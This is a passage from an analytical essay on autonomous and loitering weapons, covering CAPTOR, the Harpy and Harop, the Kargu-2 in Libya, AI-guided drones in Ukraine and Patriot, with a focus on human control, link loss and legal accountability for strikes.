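The treaty limits on delay hardly apply to CAPTOR. The Hague Convention covers contact mines, so of its three bans, only the one on torpedoes that stay live after missing would affect CAPTOR. The amended protocol does not cover anti-ship mines at sea. The general duties to distinguish military targets and take precautions still apply, but they set no specific time limit. The question is becoming practical again because a successor called Hammerhead is listed as under development in the U.S. Navy's *US Navy Mines* (2025). Janes' *General Dynamics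 Mission Systems to prototype Hammerhead encapsulated mine* reports that it will use a newer torpedo and cover a larger area.

### Leaving the ban on anti-personnel mines

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 deals with the delay by banning victim-activated anti-personnel mines. Its preamble, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, cites the mines' severe consequences "for years after emplacement". The convention had 164 member states in April 2025, according to the ICRC. Russia, China and the United States have never joined.

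Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, five NATO members that border Russia, then left the treaty. Their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. Their governments argued that the military threat from Russia had grown sharply since they joined, that Russia uses such mines widely in Ukraine, and that their own forces needed the same freedom to defend a long land border. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, which has no provision for suspension. A member that is at war when it withdraws stays bound until the war ends.

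The International Committee of the Red Cross had already answered this kind of reasoning in *Anti-personnel mines* (2025), which calls such security a "false promise". The article points to mines in Cambodia and Croatia that still threaten shepherds, returning refugees and children decades after the fighting. It credits the treaty with a drastic fall in casualties and with helping 30 contaminated countries declare themselves mine-free. The committee has also long disputed the military case for these mines. Its 1996 study *Anti-personnel Landmines* found that their human toll far outweighed their limited military use, and a meeting of military experts unanimously agreed with its conclusions. That study is now thirty years old, and the war in Ukraine has since shown that dense minefields can slow a modern army, although anti-vehicle mines, which the treaty allows, caused much of the delay.

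The five governments can fairly say that they would be mining their own land and would have every reason to record the mines and clear them later. They also remain bound by Amended Protocol II, with its rules on fences, patrols and self-destruction. But the protocol excuses an army from fencing, monitoring and clearing its hand-laid mines if enemy action forces it out of the area. These countries want the mines in case of invasion, which is also when they are most likely to lose control of them. The duty to protect civilians from the minefield would then pass, as far as feasible, to the invading army.

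## Harpy and Harop: loitering weapons with and without operator approval

The Harpy is a loitering munition that Israel developed in the 1980s and 1990s to attack air defences. Like a mine, it waits for something to set it off, but it waits in the air over enemy territory and dives on a radar when one starts transmitting. The Harop, a later weapon from the Harpy's manufacturer, can stay in the air for just as long, but it carries a camera, and an operator has to approve its attack.

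### How the Harpy finds a radar

Air defence crews need radar to see aircraft, but a radar gives away its position whenever it transmits. Crews therefore move their radars around and keep them switched off for much of the time, so an attacker may know that a radar is somewhere in a valley without knowing where. The Harpy deals with this in five steps:

1. Planners program a route to a loitering area and a list of the radar frequency bands to attack.
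2. A crew launches the Harpy from a canister on land or on a ship.
3. The Harpy flies to the area and circles there, listening for radar signals.
4. Its computer compares any signal it picks up with the stored list.
5. If the signal matches, the Harpy homes in on it, dives and explodes. If the radar goes silent first, the Harpy can break off and return to circling.

Two academics, Bode and Watts, pieced this sequence together in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023) from the specialist press and publications by the manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI). They cite IAI for an endurance of nine hours and a communication range of 200 km, which is different from the weapon's flight range. IAI's current brochure, *HARPY* (2025), contains no figures, but *HARPY*, a sales page from the American company Palladyne AI, also lists missions of up to nine hours.

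IAI advertises the Harpy as "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget". In that mode the last human decision is the launch, which can come as long as nine hours before the strike. Armies may not always use it this way. According to Bode and Watts, the Harpy gained a data link in the early 2000s so that operators could designate targets remotely, and outsiders can't verify which mode an army uses.

A radar crew that notices an ordinary missile coming can switch off for a few minutes until the danger has passed. Because Harpys can wait overhead for hours, the crew would have to keep its radar off for that long, which helps the attacker's aircraft almost as much as destroying the radar would. IAI describes the result as "a safe corridor inside enemy airspace".

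Operator approval would be hard to add to the Harpy's attack sequence. A radar may transmit for only a few seconds, so it could be silent again before the operator answered. The Harpy also has no camera, so the operator would see only a frequency and a direction, which the computer has already checked. The operator would know more than the computer only if he could plot the signal on a map and look up what was nearby.

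### What the Harop adds

IAI began work on the Harop in the late 1990s and showed it publicly in 2009. It has a daylight and infrared camera and a two-way data link to a control shelter, where an operator watches the video. IAI's brochure *HAROP* (2025) lists an endurance of nine hours. An older article from FlightGlobal, an aviation news site, lists six hours and describes a satellite link that lets the operator select targets throughout the flight.

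Bode and Watts identify four points at which the operator has some control. He chooses the loitering area, and he can redirect the Harop on its way there or after it arrives. When a possible target appears on the video, he inspects it and decides whether to attack. He can also call off an attack he has already approved, which makers call a "wave-off", and the Harop can then make another attack.

The interval starts when the operator approves the strike, as it started with the "go" order for the nuclear bombers. A Harop may have been flying for eight hours by then, but the operator decided to hit this particular vehicle only just before the approach and dive.

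If the link fails before the operator has approved an attack, the Harop should not attack anything, just as a bomber doesn't attack if its crew never receives the "go" order. If the link fails after approval, the operator can't call off the attack, and it will probably go ahead.

The operator also has little time to wave off an attack. A munition flying at 200 knots, the speed IAI gives for the smaller Mini Harpy, covers the last 2 km in about 20 seconds. In that time the operator has to notice a change, decide to abort and send the command, and the aircraft has to turn away. IAI (2017) advertises the Harop's ability to abort in real time as a way "to avoid collateral damage". It may well do that when a bus drives slowly into view, but it will help less when a child runs out of a doorway.

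### Waiting for a target and choosing one

A long wait and a machine's choice of target do not always go together, as two kinds of missile show. An ordinary anti-radiation missile, such as the American HARM, homes in on radar signals as the Harpy does. In its simplest use, an aircraft's crew detects a radar that is already transmitting and fires at it. At twice the speed of sound, the missile covers 80 km in about two minutes. Nobody can normally recall it, but a person chose that radar. Bode and Watts quote the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who writes that homing weapons have "a very limited ability in time and space to search for targets".

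The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk also had a short flight, but it had to search for its target. It entered service on American surface ships in 1982 and on submarines in 1983, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. A crew fired it in the general direction of an enemy ship. *Raytheon (General Dynamics) AGM/BGM/RGM/UGM-109 Tomahawk*, a technical history of the missile, describes how it began to weave from side to side some distance before the ship's expected position, listening for radar signals and using its own radar to lock onto a target. It then flew toward the target just above the waves.

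The missile had to search for its target because ships move. At 880 km/h, it took about 31 minutes to reach its maximum range of 460 km. By then, a warship steaming at 30 knots could be 29 km from its last known position, anywhere in a circle of about 2,600 square kilometres that could also contain a merchant ship. The crew intended to hit a particular enemy ship, but which ship the missile hit depended on its radar.

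| Weapon | Longest flight | What people chose before launch | What settles the particular target | Can a person stop it after launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile | A few minutes | One radar | The crew's decision to fire at it | Normally not |
| Anti-ship Tomahawk | About half an hour | An enemy ship and where to look for it | The missile's radar lock | No |
| Harpy, fire-and-forget | 9 hours | An area and a list of frequency bands | A signal that matches the list | No |
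| Harop | 9 hours | An area | The operator's approval | Yes, while the link works |

The Harpy and the Harop wait equally long, but the Harpy's way of selecting a target is closer to that of a Tomahawk that flew for half an hour than to the Harop's. The people who launch a Harpy have even less to do with the choice of a particular target than the crew that launches a Tomahawk, because they need not have any one radar in mind. With the Harop, an operator in the control shelter approves the target hours after launch.

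The US Navy retired the anti-ship Tomahawk in the early 1990s. One of the newest versions, the Block Va, again has a seeker for moving ships. Operators can redirect Block V missiles in flight, so a crew that learns that the enemy ship has moved, or that a ferry is near it, may be able to change the missile's course.

### A radar beside a hospital

Suppose a commander launches one of these weapons at noon to loiter over a 20 km by 20 km area that contains three hospitals. At 2 p.m. an enemy crew switches on a mobile radar that it has parked beside one of the hospitals.

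If the weapon is a Harpy in fire-and-forget mode, it picks up the signal, finds the frequency on its list and dives. Its seeker does not detect the hospital. The commander may have a map that shows the hospital, but he does not know that a radar is there, and nobody on his side knows that an attack is under way. Only the radar crew can stop the attack, by switching the radar off in time. They can see the hospital and may suspect that Harpys are nearby, but they would switch off to save themselves, and the patients would be safe only until the crew switched the radar on again.

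The Harop's operator may not notice the radar. IAI describes the weapon's seeker as a camera, and on camera a radar looks much the same whether it is on or off. Airforce Technology, a trade site, also lists an anti-radar homing system, but IAI's current brochure does not mention one. Without that system, the operator has to spot the radar vehicle on the video or hear about the signal from someone else.

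Once the operator finds the radar, he can see a large building next to it. He may recognise it as a hospital from a red cross on the roof or from a list of protected sites. Without either, he may see only a large building. Minab shows the risk, since a school there stayed on a target list for years despite its painted playground.

An operator who does recognise the hospital can wait for the radar to move, since the Harop has up to seven hours of flight left. He can also choose the direction and steepness of the dive to keep the blast away from the wards, or decide that the attack isn't worth it. FlightGlobal gives the warhead's weight as 23 kg, small enough that a careful strike on a radar guiding missiles at aircraft might be lawful even near a hospital. If an ambulance pulls up after he approves the strike, he has the seconds of the dive to abort the attack.

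The enemy is partly to blame in either case. Additional Protocol I requires parties, wherever possible, to place medical units where attacks on military targets won't endanger them, and it forbids using medical units as shields. But an enemy's violation doesn't release the attacker from the duty to take precautions.

The commander who launches the Harpy has to take all those precautions at noon. He can easily find out where the hospitals are, but he also has to ask whether the enemy is likely to park radars near them, whether any civilian radar in the area uses a frequency on the list, and whether his answers will still hold at nine in the evening. If radars turned up at random points in the area, the chance that a given one was within 200 metres of a hospital would be about 1 in 1,000, because three circles of that size cover 0.38 of the area's 400 square kilometres. But radar crews don't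 choose their sites at random. If the enemy deliberately puts one radar in fifty beside a hospital, the chance rises to about 2%, about twenty times as high. The commander therefore most needs to know how this enemy behaves, which he can't learn from a map.

The commander can lower the risk by drawing a smaller area, shortening the flight or removing frequencies from the list. He could also send a Harop instead. The duty to choose the less harmful means may require this if the Harop would do the job equally well, but it may not do so against a radar that transmits for ten seconds an hour. If he does send a Harop, he can leave the judgment about the hospital to the operator, as long as the operator has a list of protected sites, a working link and enough time to look.

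If the strike kills patients, an investigator can ask the Harop's operator why he approved an attack on the building on his screen when he could have refused. The investigator can ask the Harpy's commander only why he accepted the risk of such an attack. If the commander launched over a town despite reports that the enemy was hiding radars at hospitals, his decision looks reckless. If he had no such reports, had checked the map and had kept the area small, it is hard to find anyone on his side to blame.

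### What makers claim about 24 loitering munitions

Most makers now advertise the Harop's arrangement. Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 24 loitering munitions, which at least 16 states have acquired between them. Eight are Israeli and four American. China, Russia, Taiwan and Turkey account for two each, and Australia, Britain, Poland and South Korea for one each. Bode and Watts deliberately included both established and newer producers, so the catalogue is not a random sample. They left out weapons used by armed groups. They also left out Iran's Shahed-136, because they had too little data on its automation and doubted that it was a loitering munition. They described how automation supports each weapon's movement and targeting, but gave no scores.

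In *Written Evidence (AIW0014)*, a submission to a British parliamentary inquiry, Watts lists the types of sources used for the catalogue: makers' marketing and press releases, defence ministry material, and reports from non-governmental organisations and the news media. He warns that these sources give a general idea of how autonomy could be used but can't establish how it is used in practice. Researchers generally can't tell whether a given weapon is autonomous, because they can't verify the operator's role in a strike. The catalogue also includes Britain's Fire Shadow, which never entered service and whose cancellation cost the defence ministry £95 million, so a count of features in the catalogue can include those of weapons that armies don't have.

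Makers of loitering weapons generally state that an operator must check the target visually and approve the strike, and many also advertise a wave-off, the ability to call off an attack. The maker of the American Switchblade 300, which fits in a backpack, claims that its operator can do this if, for example, a civilian enters the area.

Bode and Watts doubt that operators can always check the target in this way, for two kinds of reason, the first of which concerns the weapon. Some munitions already in service appear to have a dormant ability to find, select and strike targets without approval, and some makers hint at this in their advertising. An official at AeroVironment, which makes the Switchblade, said the technology for a fully autonomous mission more or less exists. Bode and Watts found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 munitions, Russia's Lancet-3 and Turkey's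 Kargu-2, a small drone whose reported use in Libya caused a long dispute.

The second kind of reason concerns the operator. A soldier with a backpack munition may be under fire, unlike the calm person at a screen shown in advertisements, and people under pressure tend to accept a machine's suggestions. The Polish company WB Group claims that one person can control up to ten of its Warmate munitions in a coordinated attack. If all ten presented a target within the same minute, the operator would have an average of six seconds for each. Every attack would still need his approval, so he would formally be in the loop, but he would not have enough time to notice a hospital.

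These doubts are based on technical descriptions, statements by officials and earlier research on how people use automation. They are a good reason to distrust the claim that a person always checks the target, but they don't show how often operators approve one without checking. Nobody outside the armies concerned has the records to find out.

Bode and Watts's argument about the size of the strike area is weaker. The munitions in the catalogue for use against people or armour can fly for 15 minutes to 6 hours, over ranges of 5 to 50 km. A strike could therefore fall anywhere within a radius of up to 50 km, or about 7,850 square kilometres, and they compare this with the danger from inaccurate explosive weapons. But a searching weapon, unlike an inaccurate rocket, hits something that matches a description, so the size of the area matters less if the description is good. It still matters to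 the commander, who has to know what else in the area would match and what might be standing beside it.

Manufacturers' figures also need to be treated with caution. IAI (2019) gave the Mini Harpy an endurance of two hours when it introduced the weapon, but its current product page gives "at least 80 minutes" and its brochure, *MINI HARPY* (2025), gives one hour. The weapon may have changed, or the figures may assume different conditions. Still, endurance is easy to measure, and a company whose figures for it differ by a factor of two is not a reliable source on how carefully operators check their targets. IAI's use of "autonomous" is also ambiguous. The Harop's brochure advertises both "autonomous platform operation" and "man-in-the-loop attack", which are consistent if the first phrase means only that the aircraft flies itself.

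### Accepted practice or lowered standard

Governments that see nothing new in such weapons can point to how old the weapons are. In a 2020 paper for the UN talks, quoted by Watts, the United States described "substantial State practice in using autonomous functions and features in weapon systems for decades". CAPTOR and the anti-ship Tomahawk were in service by the early 1980s. Israel has sold versions of the Harpy to China, India, South Korea and Turkey, according to Bode and Watts. On this view, the law of war has for forty years been adequate for weapons that search for targets, and commanders have always been responsible for where and when they used them.

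Bode and Watts see the same history as a warning. They argue that each such weapon helped to set a standard for how much human control is acceptable, and that states neither acknowledged nor examined what they were accepting. Once armies regard it as normal for a commander to choose only an area and a type of target, the next weapon needs no special justification. The targets have also changed since the first loitering munitions, which attacked radars. Of the 24 in the catalogue, 14 have versions or settings for attacking people, and makers advertise 18 for use in towns and cities.

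IAI built the Harop after the Harpy and gave it an operator, so the two weapons do not show a steady loss of human control. IAI may have added the operator as much for technical reasons as on principle. A computer can match a radar frequency fairly easily, but recognising a vehicle on video is much harder, and Bode and Watts cite an assessment of most target-recognition software as "rather rudimentary". As the software improves, an army will have less technical need for an operator and will keep one only if it values the operator's judgment or the law requires it.

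The Mini Harpy combines the Harpy's radar seeker with the Harop's camera, and IAI offers "Man in the loop (MITL) or Fully Autonomous operation as an option". At the 2019 launch, the company stressed that operators kept control "up to the last moment". Its 2025 brochure still mentions a man in the loop, but also describes automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types". It is unclear from IAI's descriptions whether the autonomous option covers everything the camera can find or only radars. If it covers only radars, the Mini Harpy is a smaller Harpy with a camera added, but if it also covers vehicles seen on video, the buyer can move the decision about each target from an operator to a computer by changing a setting.

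Forty years of radar-hunting weapons provide little support for that second use. A radar that transmits on a military frequency is very likely to be military, and few civilians have any reason to own one. Bode and Watts make a similar point about armoured vehicles, which civilians seldom have, and contrast them with bridges and people, whose status depends on how they are being used or what they are doing. States that accepted the Harpy accepted a weapon with an unusually reliable target description. The case for a weapon that picks out trucks or people depends on how well its own target description works, and the Harpy's record is not evidence of that.

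## Libya and Ukraine: drones that attack after the operator's link is lost

A Harop operator can refuse an attack or call it off only while the radio link works, so an army that expects drones tries to break the link. A jammer does this by broadcasting noise on the drone's frequencies to block the operator's signal. In Ukraine, Russian units put portable jammers beside the equipment they most want to protect, and each covers a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres. That figure comes from *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by CSIS, a Washington research institute, that drew on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers.

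Because these jammers sit next to the targets, the link tends to fail in the last few hundred metres of the flight. That is when the operator sees the target most clearly and is most likely to notice that something is wrong. Hills and buildings also break the link when a drone dives behind them and loses its line of sight to the operator. The earlier recall model assumed that the link had a 90% chance of working regardless of conditions at the target. The chance may be close to zero beside a jammer, even if the radio has worked perfectly until then.

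### What a drone can do when its link fails

What happens next depends on how somebody set up the drone before the flight. There are four basic options.

| Setting | What the drone does | Who settles what it hits |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Flies back towards its launch point | Nobody, because there is no attack |
| Crash harmlessly | Comes down on empty ground, ideally with its warhead disarmed | Nobody, if the ground really is empty |
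| Continue | Flies on to the target the operator has already marked | The operator, before the link failed |
| Search | Looks for an object that matches a stored description and attacks it | The software, within limits that people set |

The "return" setting works like the rule that nuclear bombers turn back unless ordered to continue, but an enemy with a cheap jammer could turn away every drone. Armies therefore have a strong reason to prefer one of the last two settings.

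With "continue", the operator can no longer recall the drone, but it still attacks the object he chose, as a fire-and-forget missile does. Only "search" lets the machine choose the target. An expert interviewed in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, described "search" this way: the operator guides the drone to the right area, and if contact fails, the drone looks for a target and identifies it by itself.

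Software meant to continue an attack on a marked target can end up searching for one, even if no one intended it to. If smoke or trees briefly hide the marked truck, the software has to find it again and may select a similar truck parked alongside. A careful designer would limit how far from the original spot the software may search and for how long.

### What the UN experts wrote about Libya

The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that dives onto its target and explodes. In March 2020, the forces of Libya's UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove back General Khalifa Haftar's troops near Tripoli. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The Panel said users had programmed these systems to attack without a data link to an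 operator, which gave them "in effect, a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". News outlets around the world asked whether a machine had decided to kill a person for the first time.

The Panel claimed less than that in the text that the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces. The sentence about the convoys lists ordinary armed drones, the Kargu-2 and other loitering munitions together, so it doesn't attribute any particular attack to a Kargu-2. It also says the soldiers were "remotely engaged", which fits a drone with an operator at least as well as one without. The sentence about programming mainly describes what the weapons could do, and gives no instance of a Kargu-2 that chose a target after losing its link.

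The Panel did not clearly report a death either. It wrote that Haftar's forces suffered "significant casualties" under continual harassment from armed drones and autonomous weapons, without separating the casualties caused by each. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) took this to mean that the autonomous weapons had probably killed someone. But the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the US military academy at West Point, noted that the Panel did not say so for certain.

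STM, the manufacturer, denied that the drone had acted alone, saying that its missions were "fully performed by the operator, in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". Bode and Watts point out that before the UN report, the company had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". STM had a commercial reason to promote the drone's autonomy before the report and to play it down afterwards, so neither statement is strong evidence of what happened near Tripoli. Both statements could be true, since a drone can have an autonomous mode that its buyers have never switched on.

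A soldier sees the same quadcopter dive at him in either mode, and the wreckage contains the same camera and computer. The modes may differ only in one software setting. Investigators can't tell who chose the target unless they can get the operator's records or read the drone's memory.

The same uncertainty applies to the Bumblebee, a drone that Ukrainian troops use. It comes from Swift Beat, a company owned by former Google head Eric Schmidt. According to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview with a Ukrainian developer, the Bumblebee can work with or without a pilot, even under jamming. Working without a pilot might mean finishing an attack that the pilot started, or finding a target by itself.

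### Terminal guidance in Ukraine

The technique that Ukraine has adopted on a large scale is terminal guidance, also called last-mile navigation. It corresponds to the "continue" setting and usually works like this:

1. A pilot flies the drone towards the target by watching the picture from its camera.
2. Software on the drone may highlight objects that it recognises, such as trucks or tanks.
3. The pilot marks one of them and confirms the attack.
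4. The software locks onto that object, follows it from one video frame to the next and takes over the steering.
5. The drone keeps flying towards the object even if the link fails.

In *Lethal algorithms*, the weapons expert Amy McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian drone that hit a Russian tank in November 2025 after losing its link to the operator. A person had already selected the tank.

The farther away the software can lock on to a target, the longer the pilot has to call off the attack. CSIS reports that the lock-on distance has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 km in combat, and to 2 km in the best conditions. Suppose a drone flies at 100 km/h towards a tank with a jammer that covers 300 metres. If the pilot locks on from 1 km, he can call off the attack for about 25 seconds, but nobody can stop the drone for the last 11. If he can lock on only from 300 metres, he loses the link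 as soon as he does. However, at 1 km he has to choose the target when it looks less than a third as large on his screen as it would at 300 metres. Radio delays of two or three seconds, which CSIS also mentions, use up some of the extra time.

### How well it works and how common it is

CSIS credits autonomous navigation with raising the share of drones that hit their targets from about 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures come from interviews, some of them with companies that sell the technology, and are not quite consistent. CSIS also describes the improvement as three- to fourfold, which is right only if the original rate was 20%. The midpoints of the two ranges give a fivefold improvement. CSIS adds that precision is "not very high" and that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on an exact point. An army may count such a strike as a hit even if it endangers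 people near the target.

In September 2026 the Ukrainian government announced the results of a drone trial. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly 2 km, lock onto a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Six of seven companies managed this in at least two out of three attempts and received a recommendation for purchase. Three attempts are too few to measure a hit rate, because a product that hits only half the time has a 50% chance of passing. The published rules also don't mention any civilian vehicles on the course, so the trial didn't test whether anyone would pick the right vehicle.

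The ministry also announced that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the beginning of the year, but it gave no absolute number. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million it built that year. Trench Art, a military newsletter, dates large-scale use of AI guidance to 2025 on short-range attack drones and to 2026 on longer-range ones. McAuliffe writes that reliable totals don't exist but that such systems seem to be a small share of the drones both sides have used.

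That share could grow quickly because the equipment is cheap. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law already mass-produces a guidance module priced at $50 to $100, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The Australian Army Research Centre reports that Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million small attack drones a year by 2025. Modules for all the drones made in a year would cost $225 million to $450 million.

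### The drone that hit a wall in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented claim that a drone chose its own target in this war concerns a Russian Molniya, which resembles a large model aeroplane. On 6 July 2026 it crashed into a wall near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reported for the New York Times that Ukrainian officials and drone experts who examined the wreckage concluded that people had sent the drone to the gas station. Its software, they concluded, was meant to pick the exact target on arrival, most likely the propane tanks.

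They had several reasons. Investigators found no antenna for an operator's signals, and the drone had flown in a group of about six that sent out no radio signals, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The drone contained a small Nvidia computer. Neither the missing antenna nor the computer proves much alone. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without antennas could be following a programmed route. The same Nvidia computer can also be used for terminal guidance, as an analyst quoted by UNITED24 Media said of other Russian drones.

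The strongest evidence was in the computer's memory, which the Russians had not encrypted. Ukrainian experts said it contained pictures of the terrain along the route and code that showed which objects the drone had learned to recognise and attack. But their account is the only public evidence of what the code contained, and they work for one side in the war. The Times photographed the computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Meduza noted that the wreckage of the fatal drone did not appear in the article. Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, said that if the findings hold up, the strike is the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone of this kind.

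Even if they do, headlines such as *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) overstate the software's role. People chose the gas station, and the software chose at most which part of it to hit. The drone then missed. Unless the software mistook the wall for a propane tank, the deaths were caused by a navigation error in a city, not by its choice of target. A gas station is normally a civilian object. If this one had no military use, the people who sent the drone there were attacking civilian property, and they are as responsible as if a pilot had steered it.

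### What else the two sides are known to have done

Claims about other Russian drones are less well supported. Ukraine's military intelligence says that the V2U selects its own targets, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*, and McAuliffe writes that versions from late 2025 had no communications equipment. Without it, an operator could not have chosen a target during the flight, but someone could have chosen one before launch. A Ukrainian general made a similar claim about the MS001, an upgraded Shahed, in a post that Tom's Hardware reported. In the same post he complained about slow procurement in his own army, which gave him a reason to make the Russian drone sound impressive.

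The most serious claim about Ukraine comes from a defence manufacturer named Kokhanovskyy. In June 2026 he told New Scientist about a single test two years earlier, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front near Bakhmut, set to destroy whatever they found. They killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Kokhanovskyy said that the drones had no connection and sent back no video, and that "everything it sees will be killed". Someone must have learned of the deaths another way, perhaps from a reconnaissance drone, and that person's evidence would be useful. Small Wars Journal still treated the report as unconfirmed in August. McAuliffe doubts that the drones selected their own targets, because some reports describe them as pre-programmed.

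If the account is true, this case comes closer to a machine deciding to kill a person than anything known about Libya or Zaporizhzhia, because nobody had picked out those two soldiers or even a building near them.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, has also said that his country tested drones in Crimea that select targets without a pilot. Meduza found no reports of deaths from those tests, and McAuliffe writes that the system is not in mass production. Fedorov's statement seems to conflict with the defence ministry's assurance that "a human still makes the decision to carry out a strike", unless the ministry was describing only its usual practice and not experiments.

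It is well established that both armies use software to finish attacks on targets that people have marked. Both have very probably tested drones that select targets themselves, but it is unknown how often they have done so or how many people such drones have killed. Russia usually tests AI tools in combat and expands the use of those that work, according to Small Wars Journal's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), a summary of a study by Bondar. If the flights over Zaporizhzhia fit that pattern, they are an early stage of it.

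### Who answers for a strike after the link fails

Suppose a commander approves attacks on military trucks around a road junction, and a drone loses its link to the operator and then hits a civilian water truck there.

If the drone was set to continue its attack after losing its link, the pilot had marked that truck. An investigator can ask what he saw when he locked on and whether he could tell a water truck from a fuel truck at 1 km. If he could not tell and attacked anyway, he may have been reckless. He has a good defence if a family car pulled up beside a real military truck during the last 11 seconds, when nobody could stop the drone. The defence is weaker on a busy road, where he could have foreseen before locking on that cars might come close.

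Now suppose the link failed 3 km away, before the pilot had marked anything, and the drone went on to search the junction for trucks. The pilot chose no target, but whoever selected the search setting had accepted in advance that the drone might attack any truck there that matched the description. If the commander approved the junction believing that a pilot would look at every truck, and the unit switched to the search setting without telling him, he did not approve the attack that took place. If he knew about the setting, his approval covered every truck in the area that the software might mistake for a military one.

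| Person | Drone continues to the marked truck | Drone searches for a truck |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Chose the truck | Chose nothing, unless he also chose the setting |
| Whoever chose the setting | Accepted that nobody could stop the attack | Left the choice of truck to the software |
| Commander | Approved an area where pilots would choose | Approved an area where software would choose, if he knew |
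| Developer | Has to make the lock stay on the marked truck | Also has to make the target description reliable |

The person who chooses the setting may not understand it. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to operate drones with these functions in as little as 30 minutes to a day. A soldier with half an hour of training will probably keep the factory default, so whoever chose that default, and the officer who accepted it, may have effectively made the decision. CSIS also cites a Ukrainian commander who said that Ukrainian jamming frequently interferes with Ukrainian drones. A unit that switches on a jammer could therefore cause a neighbouring unit's drone to start searching for a target.

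Developers have more influence over a drone that searches for targets than over one that continues to a marked target. CSIS describes a Ukrainian kit called ZIR that can recognise infantry, civilian cars, minivans, trucks and tanks. It can guide a drone to a target that a pilot has picked, but users can also load a mission to find and attack targets within a zone without any communication. Recognising civilian cars can help the drone avoid them, but it also lets somebody put them on the target list. A developer who knows that the software confuses minivans with military vehicles and doesn't tell the army would share the blame for any mistaken attacks that result.

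Nvidia is much further removed. It told Kramer that the computer in the Russian drones was a consumer product that it does not sell in Russia, though resellers do. Nvidia did not supply the target description or decide to put the computer on a weapon, so the case for blaming it is weak, unless it knew that particular resellers were supplying weapon makers and did nothing.

Armies have a selfish reason to be careful with the search setting, since a drone that attacks any truck may attack one of theirs. The expert who described the setting to UNN warned that on a 200 km flight, a system error could endanger friendly troops as well as civilians. An army's concern for its own troops gives civilians some indirect protection near the front line, but hardly any deep in enemy territory, where the army has no troops.

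### The records that would prove who chose

To establish who chose the target of one particular strike, an investigator would need five things:

1. The order that approved the area, the period and the types of target.
2. The mission file, with the link-loss setting, the target list, the limits of any search and the name of whoever entered them.
3. The software version and its test results, including how often it confused civilian objects with military ones.
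4. The control station's recording of the video and the pilot's commands, with the time at which the link failed.
5. The drone's own log of what it saw and did afterwards.

The explosion usually destroys the drone's log. Zaporizhzhia was unusual because some of the drones did not explode and their memory was readable. CSIS reports that Ukraine encrypts the software on its drones so that Russia can't copy it. As a result, an outside investigator could probably learn nothing from the wreckage of a Ukrainian drone without the army's help.

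The other four records can survive the explosion, and together they are normally enough to show whether a person or the software chose the target. If the recording shows that the pilot marked the truck before the link failed, and the drone hit that truck, the pilot chose it. If he had marked nothing and the mission file was set to "search", the software chose it, within limits set by the people named in the file. The missing log is needed mainly to find out why the software picked that truck.

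Keeping such records should be feasible. Ukraine's defence ministry counted nearly 820,000 verified drone strikes in 2025, according to Biggs (2026) in *Ukraine says drone campaign logged nearly 820,000 verified strikes in 2025*, so it already has a system for confirming individual strikes. Recording the link-loss setting and the time of the pilot's lock would add two entries per strike. Getting access to the records is harder, because the attacker holds all four. The UN Panel could have settled the argument over the Kargu-2 with a mission file and a recording from the control station, but only the forces that launched the drones, or their Turkish supporters, could have provided them.

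## Patriot and the laboratory: what a human with a veto contributes

Outsiders rarely see the records that would show who chose a drone's target in Ukraine. Investigators had much better evidence about two mistaken Patriot shootdowns during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, because the attackers and the victims were allies. Patriot, a US Army air defence system, destroyed a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen. Both times, people on the ground had the power to prevent the shot.

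### What a Patriot operator decides

A Patriot battery tracks objects by radar. Its computer classifies them as aircraft, ballistic missiles or anti-radiation missiles, based on how they fly and whether they answer an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. An operator can also abort an interceptor in flight. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, whereas Patriot operates in the much more crowded air below. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes that the Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode. It changed its practice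 after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrived too fast for a person to work through every step.

### The Tornado, 23 March 2003

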